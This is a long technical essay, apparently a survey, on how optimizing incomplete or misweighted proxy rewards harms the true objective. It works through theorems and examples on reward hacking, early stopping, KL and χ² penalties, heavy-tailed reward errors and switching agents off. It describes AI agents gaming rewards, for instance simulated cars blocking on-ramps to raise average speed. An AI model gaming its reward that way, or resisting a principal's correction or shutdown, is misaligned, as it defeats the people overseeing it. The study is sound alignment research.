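The sensitivity of attribute i is how much the true objective gains from one more unit of resources spent on that attribute. The set is compact if three conditions hold. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero. Second, U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some positive number, so lowering an attribute by one unit always frees at least a fixed amount of resources.

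The first requirement is a strong form of diminishing returns. As the agent keeps moving resources from an unmeasured attribute to a measured one, each unit does less and less good for the measured attribute, while the good it would have done for the unmeasured one stays at least as large as at the start. Past some point every transfer is a net loss, and under the third requirement the losses add up without limit. In the example with x + 2y, returns don't diminish, so repeating a trade never makes it less beneficial or more harmful.

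The second requirement excludes attributes that make each other more valuable or easier to provide. A school where better readers also learn more science wouldn't satisfy it, though it might still satisfy compactness for some other reason.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might overlook this. The paper's own example supports this criticism.

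### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorems with a platform that ranks content for its users. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. The designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

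In the paper's plot, the true objective rises, levels off and then falls as the agent keeps raising the proxy. A second plot shows an eventual loss for every possible pair of measured attributes. According to the caption, this happens because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

The example doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, because they require C to rise strictly with every attribute, and a sum of squares does that only above zero. In the best state, all four attributes are at 5 and the total is 20. An agent that maximizes the sum of ad revenue and engagement ends with each of those at √50, or about 7.07, and with diversity and well-being at 0. The total is then about 14.1, a loss of 5.9. Lowering the floors wouldn't increase the loss. Moving well-being from 0 to −3 would add 9 to C, which uses resources instead of freeing them. Even with floors of −10, the agent would therefore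 leave both unmeasured attributes at 0, contrary to the conclusion of Theorem 1.

The rise and fall in the plots can still be correct. Suppose all four attributes start at 4, for a total of 16, and the agent first uses up the spare resources. Ad revenue and engagement rise to 5.83 each, and the total reaches 19.7. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and the total falls to 14.1. This is proxy overoptimization, and it leaves the platform worse off than at the start. If all four attributes had started at 3, the total would have risen from 12 to 18.8 and then fallen to the same 14.1, leaving the platform better off than at the start.

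With this proxy, the platform ends up worse off only if its starting total was above 14.1. The paper doesn't give the starting values. Its supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), contains the proofs but omits the starting values and the algorithm behind the plots. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reprints the plots but also omits both. The example is therefore a fair illustration of overoptimization with a limited loss, but not of an arbitrarily costly proxy.

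### How much depends on the floor

Neth uses a smaller example that does fit the theorem. The principal values two things, x and y, such as happiness and beauty, and the true objective is x + y. Resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. This sum strictly increases in both x and y, even at negative values, and the compactness condition holds. In the best state, x and y are each about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

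The table compares two floors for y and two starting states. The state (2, 2) is worth 4 and the state (3, 3) is worth 6.

| | Floor for y at 0 | Floor for y at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | (4.25, 0) | (4.32, −10) |
| Final value | 4.25 | −5.68 |
| Change from (2, 2) | +0.25 | −9.68 |
| Change from (3, 3) | −1.75 | −11.68 |
| Loss compared with the best state | 2.40 | 12.32 |

With the floor at 0, an agent that starts from (2, 2) leaves the principal slightly better off, but she would have done even better by stopping it early. If the agent doesn't change y until it has to, it reaches (4, 2), worth 6, before the value starts to fall. With the same proxy and floor, an agent that starts from (3, 3) leaves her worse off than if it had done nothing.

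The second column shows why an agent without costs of its own is dangerous. Lowering the floor to −10 lets it take another 10 units of y to gain only 0.07 more of x. A person might not bother, but this agent accepts any trade that raises the proxy. The final value is zero or less when the floor is about −4.3 or lower, so B in Theorem 2 is about −4.3 when u is 0.

Neth's first objection to the theorem, which follows from the first column, is that compactness is too weak a condition. It holds in both columns, yet the principal gains in one case and loses in the other three. The principal would expect a warning about proxies to show whether her proxy will make things worse than they are now, but Theorem 2 shows only that it would if the floor were low enough.

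In another respect it is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a lower limit. Suppose U never falls below −100. If we choose u = −100, every state satisfies U(s) ≥ u, and the set in Theorem 2 contains everything the resources allow. That set extends forever in the negative direction, so it can't be compact. But surely a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that objectives without limits cause their own difficulties in decisions under uncertainty.

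To show this, he replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The agent behaves exactly as before. With the floor at −10, the value falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.003. The principal therefore loses nearly everything she could lose, even though compactness fails.

This second objection is partly about the word "arbitrarily", since an objective with a worst possible value can't fall without limit. It doesn't reveal a mistake in the theorem, but it does show that compactness isn't why proxies fail, because the agent ends up in the same bad state whether or not the condition holds.

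### Neth's two conditions

Neth proposes two other conditions, which both use Theorem 1 but not Theorem 2. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor in every reachable state that maximizes the true objective. By Theorem 1, the agent ends with every unmeasured attribute at its floor, so it can't end in one of the best states. In the example with x and y, the best state has y at 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds with either floor.

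An agent that fails to reach the best possible state may still improve on the present. The second condition, Actual Balance, therefore compares outcomes with the starting state. It holds if some unmeasured attribute starts above its floor and every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The agent then leaves the principal worse off than if she had never used it. If y's floor is 0, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). If the floor is −10, it holds at both.

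Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. The department may gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the papers had no significance at all, the department would be worse off than it is now, however many it published. Holmström and Milgrom similarly assumed that a kitchen is worth nothing without the unmeasured part of the contractor's work.

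Both conditions require less of the principal than compactness does. For Actual Balance, she only has to rank states as better or worse, regardless of the numbers attached to them. For Minimal Balance, she only has to know which states are best. Compactness can hold for one set of numbers and fail for another that ranks states identically, as the example with limits of 0 and 1 shows.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. If the agent will drive an attribute to its floor, and any state with the attribute at its floor is worse than the present, the conclusion follows immediately. Actual Balance is still useful because it gives the principal a better question to ask, which is whether she would accept losing an unmeasured attribute, down to the point where somebody outside would step in, in return for as much as she wants of everything else.

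Actual Balance is also stronger than necessary. In the content platform example, the floors are at 0 and all four attributes start at 4, for a total of 16. With community well-being at 0, the other three could each be 5.77, for a total of 17.3. The same total is possible with diversity at 0, so Actual Balance fails. Yet an agent that maximizes ad revenue and engagement drives both unmeasured attributes to 0, and the total falls to 14.1. It would be enough to compare the start only with states in which all the unmeasured attributes are at their floors.

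Neth also suggests treating the loss compared with the best state, in the last row of the table, as the most it would be worth giving up to find and maximize the true objective instead. That loss is 2.40 with y's floor at 0 and 12.32 with the floor at −10. A principal who doesn't know where the floors are therefore doesn't know how much to spend on better measurement.

### Including every attribute with the wrong weights

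Putting every attribute in the proxy is a natural response to Theorem 1, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with everything the principal values but weigh the attributes differently. Optimizing such a proxy at least brings the agent to the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which it can't raise one attribute without lowering another. But the frontier can include very poor states. If the attributes of reachable states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind leaves the true objective at or below a given level exactly when the frontier contains a state at or below that level.

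Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its proxy includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the proxy puts enough weight on the number of meals, the system buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as possible, and satisfaction falls to its minimum.

In Neth's example with y's floor at 0, the proxy 19x + y leads to the same corner as x alone, (4.25, 0). The proxy 4x + y leads to (4, 2), which is worth 6, and 2x + y leads to a state worth 6.47, which is 0.17 less than the best. Omitting an attribute is thus the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and moderate errors in the weights lose little value, as in Baker's model.

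A proxy can also be accurate almost everywhere and still fail completely. Cross and colleagues take a continuous true objective and add a very thin spike at the worst possible state, making that state the altered version's maximum. The two objectives would nearly always agree on randomly chosen states, but an agent that fully optimized the altered version would go to the worst state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this construction isn't particularly natural. They prove that such proxies exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

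### Holding the unmeasured attributes still

For their proposed remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the compactness condition and also assume that U and C are smooth, that U is concave (it has diminishing returns), and that C is convex (each further gain takes at least as many resources as the last).

The first remedy is to use an agent that doesn't change the unmeasured attributes. The principal builds the proxy from the true objective by fixing those attributes at their present values. The proxy then equals the true objective in every state the agent can visit, so raising one raises the other. From (3, 3) in Neth's example, an agent that has to keep y at 3 can raise x to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, which is very close to the best possible. From (2, 4), which already uses all the resources, the agent can't improve the total, although moving some resources from y to x would.

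The difficulty is building an agent that avoids changing a large and unknown set of things. Researchers have tried penalizing changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the problem to remain hard.

Keeping unmeasured attributes constant might be a bad idea even if it were easy. One of the NeurIPS reviewers imagined a tree growing near the agent. If the tree's height isn't in the proxy, the agent must keep cutting the tree back. The remedy therefore suits a world in which only the agent changes things. The reviewer felt that the reply to the reviews hadn't addressed this concern.

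### Changing the proxy at intervals

The second remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At regular intervals, the principal looks at the state of the world and either gives the agent a proxy or switches the agent off.

Without further assumptions, this is worthless in the worst case, because the agent might slightly raise a measured attribute while destroying an enormous amount of an unmeasured one before the principal can react. She can guarantee against loss only by switching the agent off immediately.

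Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which disturbs attributes no more than it has to for a given gain in the proxy. (Hadfield-Menell's thesis counts only disturbances to the unmeasured attributes.) The agent may still take resources from the unmeasured attributes, but everything it takes goes into the measured ones.

With such an agent, the principal should measure the attributes with the highest current sensitivities. Resources then move to where they do more good, and by Theorem 3 the true objective rises as long as the agent stays close enough to its current state. Before the agent moves too far, the principal recalculates the sensitivities and gives it a new proxy. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this may be partly why optimization often works well in the short term. People choose objectives that suit present circumstances, and problems start when those circumstances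 have changed.

If the starting point is (2, 4), for example, x is the scarcer and more sensitive attribute. With x as the proxy, the agent moves resources from y to x, and the total rises from 6 to 6.64 as the two attributes become equal. The principal must step in at that point, or the agent will continue until y reaches its floor. She must therefore be able to react faster than the agent can change the world, and the agent must not prevent her from changing the proxy or switching the agent off.

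With more attributes, the guarantee stops holding before the agent reaches the best state. If the proxy can include J attributes, the guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Suppose the content platform has ad revenue, engagement and diversity at 3 each and well-being at 8.54, for a total of 17.5. The designer would like the agent to take resources from well-being, which is abundant. But if she measures ad revenue and engagement, the agent might take them from diversity instead, which is just as scarce as the two attributes she wants to raise.

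Combining the two remedies solves this. At each interval, the principal gives the agent a proxy made of the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent holds all the others constant. The true objective can then only rise, and it stops rising when all resources are in use and every attribute is equally sensitive. Given the assumptions about curvature, that is the best state overall.

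The table follows the platform through this procedure, supposing that each interval is long enough for the agent to finish. (When several attributes are equally sensitive, the principal can pick any of them.)

| Attributes in the proxy | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.54 |
| Ad revenue and well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
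| Engagement and well-being | 6.40 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19.40 |
| Diversity and ad revenue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

### The missing measurements

Three rounds are enough to reach the best state, but by then all four attributes have been in the proxy. The designer originally left out diversity and well-being because she couldn't measure them well. The core of Neth's objection is that the remedy assumes the principal can measure every attribute when it enters the proxy, and if she can, it isn't clear why she needs an incomplete proxy.

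She also has to know the sensitivities, which depend on the true objective. A NeurIPS reviewer had already pointed out that a principal who knew the true objective could use it as the reward. The reviewer added that she would need to know C as well, or how each attribute trades off against the others, which is hard to learn in a complex environment. Holding the other attributes constant requires still more information about things that nobody is measuring.

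The objection is convincing where an attribute can't be measured, as with a child's curiosity. It is weaker where the principal could measure any attribute but can't handle all of them at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention engineering and cognitive limits as reasons for an incomplete proxy, and these may limit how many attributes the proxy can include. For instance, a school district might be able to afford a careful assessment of one or two subjects a year and choose different ones each time. It would still have to judge which subjects most needed attention, but a rough ranking is easier to produce than a statement of everything it values.

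Neth prefers a less ambitious approach, which he calls "chill optimization". The principal chooses the best proxy she can and watches whether things are getting better or worse overall. When they start to get worse, she stops the agent and tries to find a better proxy. She doesn't need to know the sensitivities or measure each attribute, but she has no guarantee of reaching the best state. She may even end up worse off than when she started, since the first proxy could do harm from the beginning.

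This also requires that the agent let her switch it off, that she can tell whether a decline comes from the agent or from something else, such as a natural disaster or somebody working against her, and that she notice the decline in time. Starting from (2, 2) in Neth's example, stopping at the peak would leave her with a value of 6. If the decline became visible only after y had fallen to 1, she would have 5.17. If it became visible only after y had reached a floor of −10, stopping would prevent no further loss.

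## Theorems on how hard to optimize a flawed reward

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a principal who can't improve her performance measure can still weaken the bonus tied to it. A developer training an AI system can similarly limit how far training pushes the proxy, by stopping early or penalizing the system for moving away from its starting behavior. Several theorems since 2022 address how much to optimize a flawed reward. Most of them require the developer to know something about the flaw, such as how large it is or how often it produces extreme errors.

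The theorems mostly use the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. Its visit counts are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, much as the value of work was linear in the agent's actions in Baker's model.

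### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true objective. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and the developer can optimize it by any route without lowering the true objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because a plan with a higher score always cleans at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for any loss from skipping the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner.

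Wrong weights can make a proxy hackable, just as omissions can. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room cleaned. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom still scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

The safe cases depend on the robot having only eight plans. Suppose it can also clean the attic with probability ½ and otherwise do nothing. This policy scores ½ under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, while cleaning just the kitchen scores 0. The owner prefers cleaning just the kitchen, valuing it at 1 and the new policy at ½, so the proxy is now hackable.

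Theorem 1 generalizes this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the available policies include an open set (roughly, a policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities). An unhackable proxy must then rank all the policies in the same order as the true objective, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because, if two linear functions don't point in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. For example, with a true objective of (1, 1) and a proxy of (1, 0), doing one unit more of the first action and two units less of the second raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true objective by 1.

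It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, because these sets also contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. On a line, two rewards can only rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

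Unhackability is too strict a test for deciding whether to use a proxy. The measure (1, 0) also appeared in Baker's model, where a bonus based on it never lowered the value of the agent's work. The measure is hackable because a harmful step exists, but the agent had no reason to take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly points out that we can't tell from a proxy's hackability alone whether the policy it produces will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

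### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain when optimizing a proxy can start to lower the true objective. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. They assume that training roughly follows the steepest path up the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, and training starts inside the polytope, the true objective rises at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true objective may fall in the new direction.

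For example, suppose a robot divides a six-hour shift between the kitchen, the attic and standing idle. An hour in the kitchen is worth 2, an hour in the attic 3, and an idle hour 0. The proxy counts only kitchen hours. The robot starts with 2 hours in the kitchen, 3 in the attic and 1 idle, for a total value of 13. If it follows the steepest increase in the proxy, it takes time equally from the attic and from idleness until it spends 4 hours in the kitchen and 2 in the attic, for a total of 14. After that, each additional kitchen hour must come from the attic, and the total falls to 12 by the time the robot spends the whole shift in the kitchen.

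Baker's linear model couldn't produce this rise and fall. The rewards here are linear too, but the limit on hours bends the path.

To use the stopping rule, the developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true objective (ignoring any part of the rewards that no policy can affect). She tracks how much the proxy rises per unit of change in the visit counts, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. By Theorem 1, a step with a rate below this threshold is harmful under at least one true objective within θ of the proxy, while a step above it is harmful under none. If the rate falls steadily along the path, as it does in steepest ascent, stopping there gives the best worst-case result of any policy on the path.

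In the robot example, the rate falls to 87 percent of its maximum when the idle time runs out. Since 0.87 is the sine of 60 degrees, any θ above 60 degrees stops the robot at the peak of 14. The actual angle is about 79 degrees. If the developer wrongly believed it was at most 50, she would let the robot continue past the peak to 12.

The rule can also stop the robot too early. If the kitchen were worth 3 and the attic 2, the robot should carry on, because that would raise the total from 16 to 18. A developer who knew only that the angle was below 80 degrees would still stop it at 16.

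Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. The true objective rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3 percent isn't an estimate of how often this happens with rewards that people design, because people choose proxies that seem sensible and these were random.

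The angle is not enough to tell whether the proxy omits an attribute or gives it the wrong weight, because both tilt the proxy. But the fall in the robot example works as it does in the multitask model, since time spent in the kitchen displaces time spent in the attic.

A developer who can occasionally measure the true objective might prefer to watch for its peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this by showing that the true objective has at most one turning point, under fairly general conditions on how the system's outputs shift as optimization gets stronger. But that point can be a low rather than a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement among the possible patterns, so an early fall doesn't prove that the best stopping point has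 passed.

### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a reward model on people's judgments of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. A KL penalty lowers the language model's reward as its output distribution moves away from a reference model's. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the language model's probability of producing an output to the reference model's, averaged over the language model's outputs. Developers hope the reward model stays accurate near the reference model, where its training data came from.

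*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the reference model can fail to prevent overoptimization if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. The paper writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true objective and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Theorem 1 shows that some policies have an average proxy score as high as we like and a KL divergence as small as we like if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference model.

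A policy can raise its average score by producing extremely high-scoring outputs very rarely. In the table, the policy raises the probability of a score above t to 10/t, which adds roughly 10 or more to the average. Under the reference model, that probability is 1/t³ for the heavy-tailed proxy and e⁻ᵗ for the light-tailed one.

| Score threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
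|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the score has a heavy tail, the penalty for the same gain in score shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. If the true objective V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can't have a much higher V, despite its higher score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although V only ends up about where it started, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 the true objective can fall without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. They think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence.

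Their Theorem 4 covers the favorable case. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises V without limit. For a best policy to exist at every penalty, the tails must also shrink faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do. If V and X are normal with equal variance, half of every increase in the score is an increase in V.

The harm in these theorems comes from error in measuring something the proxy includes. We can describe an omitted attribute in the same notation, but the error is then the omitted value with its sign reversed, so it isn't independent of V. Theorem 4 therefore offers no reassurance about the multitask problem.

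Even an error that averages zero at every level of V can be a problem. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with variance 1, and X is noisy when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. Selecting for ever-higher scores then picks answers from the noisy range. The average V tends to 1, not to 0 as they say, because answers at the top of that range need the smallest error to reach a given score. Their point still stands, since V stops improving.

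The paper tests two open reward models for heavy tails, using up to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Since reward models still get overoptimized in practice, the paper suggests that errors may depend on true quality, which would put real systems outside Theorem 4. It also warns that future rewards could have heavier tails than these two models.

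A developer can prevent heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the objective. With capped rewards, a stock-trading system would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. The developer can instead change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence, prevents unlimited scores for a broad class of tails.

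### Proxies that work only near familiar behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behavior and picks a measure that correlates with success under that behavior. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as people drive normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

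They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true objective across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and scoring lower on the true objective than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' because it allows a proxy to misrank some policies, as long as optimizing it still beats the reference policy on the true objective.

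Their Theorem 5.1 limits the possible harm. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let G be the new policy's gain on the proxy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit counts, which is the average squared proportional change, weighted by the reference policy's visits. Then

gain in the true objective ≥ (G − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

The standardized proxy equals r times the standardized true objective plus √(1 − r²) times an error with variance 1. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the increase in the average proxy, then dividing by r, gives the bound.

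If r is 0.8 and a policy gains 1 on the proxy with χ² equal to 1, the true objective improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, and the policy could be worse than the reference. The developer should therefore maximize the proxy minus a penalty on √χ², with a weight proportional to √(1 − r²). The penalty should be larger when the proxy is less reliable, much as the bonus in the economic models should be weaker when the measure is worse.

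This rule is closely related to early stopping. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. Both rules allow a change only if the proxy's gain per unit of distance exceeds this sine. They differ in how they measure distance. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure, which is based on χ², gives great weight to behavior that is rare under the reference policy. It also blocks the trick with heavy tails, because χ² for the heavy-tailed proxy is about 100,000 in the first row of the KL table and about 100 million in the second.

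The theorem requires that the new policy do only things the reference policy sometimes does. The developer must also know r, which requires measuring the true objective under the reference policy. Gibbons warned that past correlation can be a poor guide to a measure's value as an incentive, and Theorem 5.1 shows how far a developer can rely on that correlation.

Ordinary KL penalties compare the probabilities of actions, not visit counts. In a simulation of diabetes patients, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities but makes glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the difference will matter more for agents that take many steps.

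The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
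| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Any of these penalties is far better than none. The χ² penalty is clearly better for glucose, but its advantage for the language model is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Choosing the best weight also required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

The experiments include both sources of harm. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, while the language model's proxy is a small reward model that imperfectly imitates a larger one. The theorem covers both because it depends only on the correlation.

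### How much a safe reward would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much information a reward must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns how its environment works.

The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. An untrained robot knows nothing about its environment or the true objective, so it falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold chosen between these two baselines.

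By their Theorem 1, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least D/p bits of information about the true objective. D is larger when maximizing a random reward gives results further below the threshold. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so she has to identify safe ones for roughly 1/p contingencies.

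The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that an outcome's true value is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. The first assumption is very strong. Under it, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize from one case to another.

Theorem 2 relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalization within a cluster and none between clusters, so p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. If "the power grid keeps running" is one cluster, the bound should fall to D, because a capable agent can presumably reach that cluster nearly every time. Marklund and colleagues argue that clusters may be as hard to reach as single outcomes, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable.

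The size of the bound also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for a random reward (its average result plus half a standard deviation) is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem is best read as describing the conditions under which a fixed reward would be catastrophic, not as evidence that current rewards meet them.

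The harm here comes from having too little information about the true objective, which can happen when the reward leaves out an attribute or measures it badly.

Their Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' Law", supports weaker optimization. The agent pays a KL penalty for departing from the best policies available without any information. However little information the designer can provide, optimizing some proxy at some positive strength will do better than those policies. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the uninformed policies differ in true value. It doesn't specify the right strength.

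The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true objective plus independent random noise. The noise favors no policy on average, so the first small amount of optimization always helps. This may not be true when the proxy leaves something out, as in the example of the teacher whose best bonus was zero.

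## The multitask model applied to AI agents

Holmström and Milgrom's contractor and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine both sacrifice whatever isn't measured, but they face different limits. The contractor has limited attention and finds it a burden to work harder, while the machine doesn't tire and keeps going until resources run out.

| | Multitask model | Incomplete-proxy theorems |
|---|---|---|
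| What the principal chooses | Pay rates and a salary, and sometimes ownership, rules and the grouping of tasks | Which attributes go into the proxy, and how it combines them |
| What limits the agent | Its own rising cost of effort | The resources in the world |
| Costs and motives of its own | Tires, dislikes risk, enjoys some work and can refuse the job | None |
| Noise and risk | Measurement error makes strong incentives expensive | None, since the proxy tracks its attributes exactly |
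| Unmeasured attributes | Fall gradually, or to zero if all tasks draw on one pool of attention | Fall to their floors |
| Worst result for the principal | In the contractor example, a job worth nothing | No limit, if compactness holds and the floors are low enough |
| Remedies | Weaker incentives, a change of ownership, restrictions, separate jobs | Holding unmeasured attributes constant, revising the proxy, switching the agent off |

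In Proposition 1 of the 1991 model, effort on the unmeasured task already falls to zero. Theorem 1 of the AI paper reaches the same result for much the same reason, since the agent gains by moving a shared resource from something that isn't rewarded to something that is. The AI paper also allows for unlimited loss. A contractor can't put in less than zero effort, so the worst kitchen is worth nothing, but an attribute of the world may fall very far.

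The AI theorems also have no parameter for the strength of incentives. Dividing the proxy by a hundred would leave the machine's final state unchanged, because the machine has nothing to weigh the proxy against. The economists' main remedy, a smaller bonus, would therefore have no effect.

Current AI systems don't fit either column well. A language model doesn't need a salary, but it does much useful work that no reward function checks.

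### A model between the two

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI. They conclude that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, regardless of the training method.

They begin with five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny. First, the quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, where N is at least two. Second, the evaluation reduces these to a smaller number, K. Third, the agent responds to the evaluation. Fourth, the agent has a limited budget of effort. Fifth, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly as the square of the number of tools the agent can combine.

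Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The true objective is the sum of these qualities, each multiplied by a positive weight wᵢ. The evaluation gives a weight rᵢ to each measured dimension. The agent then divides its effort as if it were maximizing a sum with the effective weights

vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured dimensions

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured dimensions

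Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the principal's own objective, which the agent has partly absorbed. At λ = 1 the agent would follow only the proxy, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine. At λ = 0 it would share the principal's objective, and Holmström and Milgrom note in passing that the principal then gets the best possible result without incentive pay.

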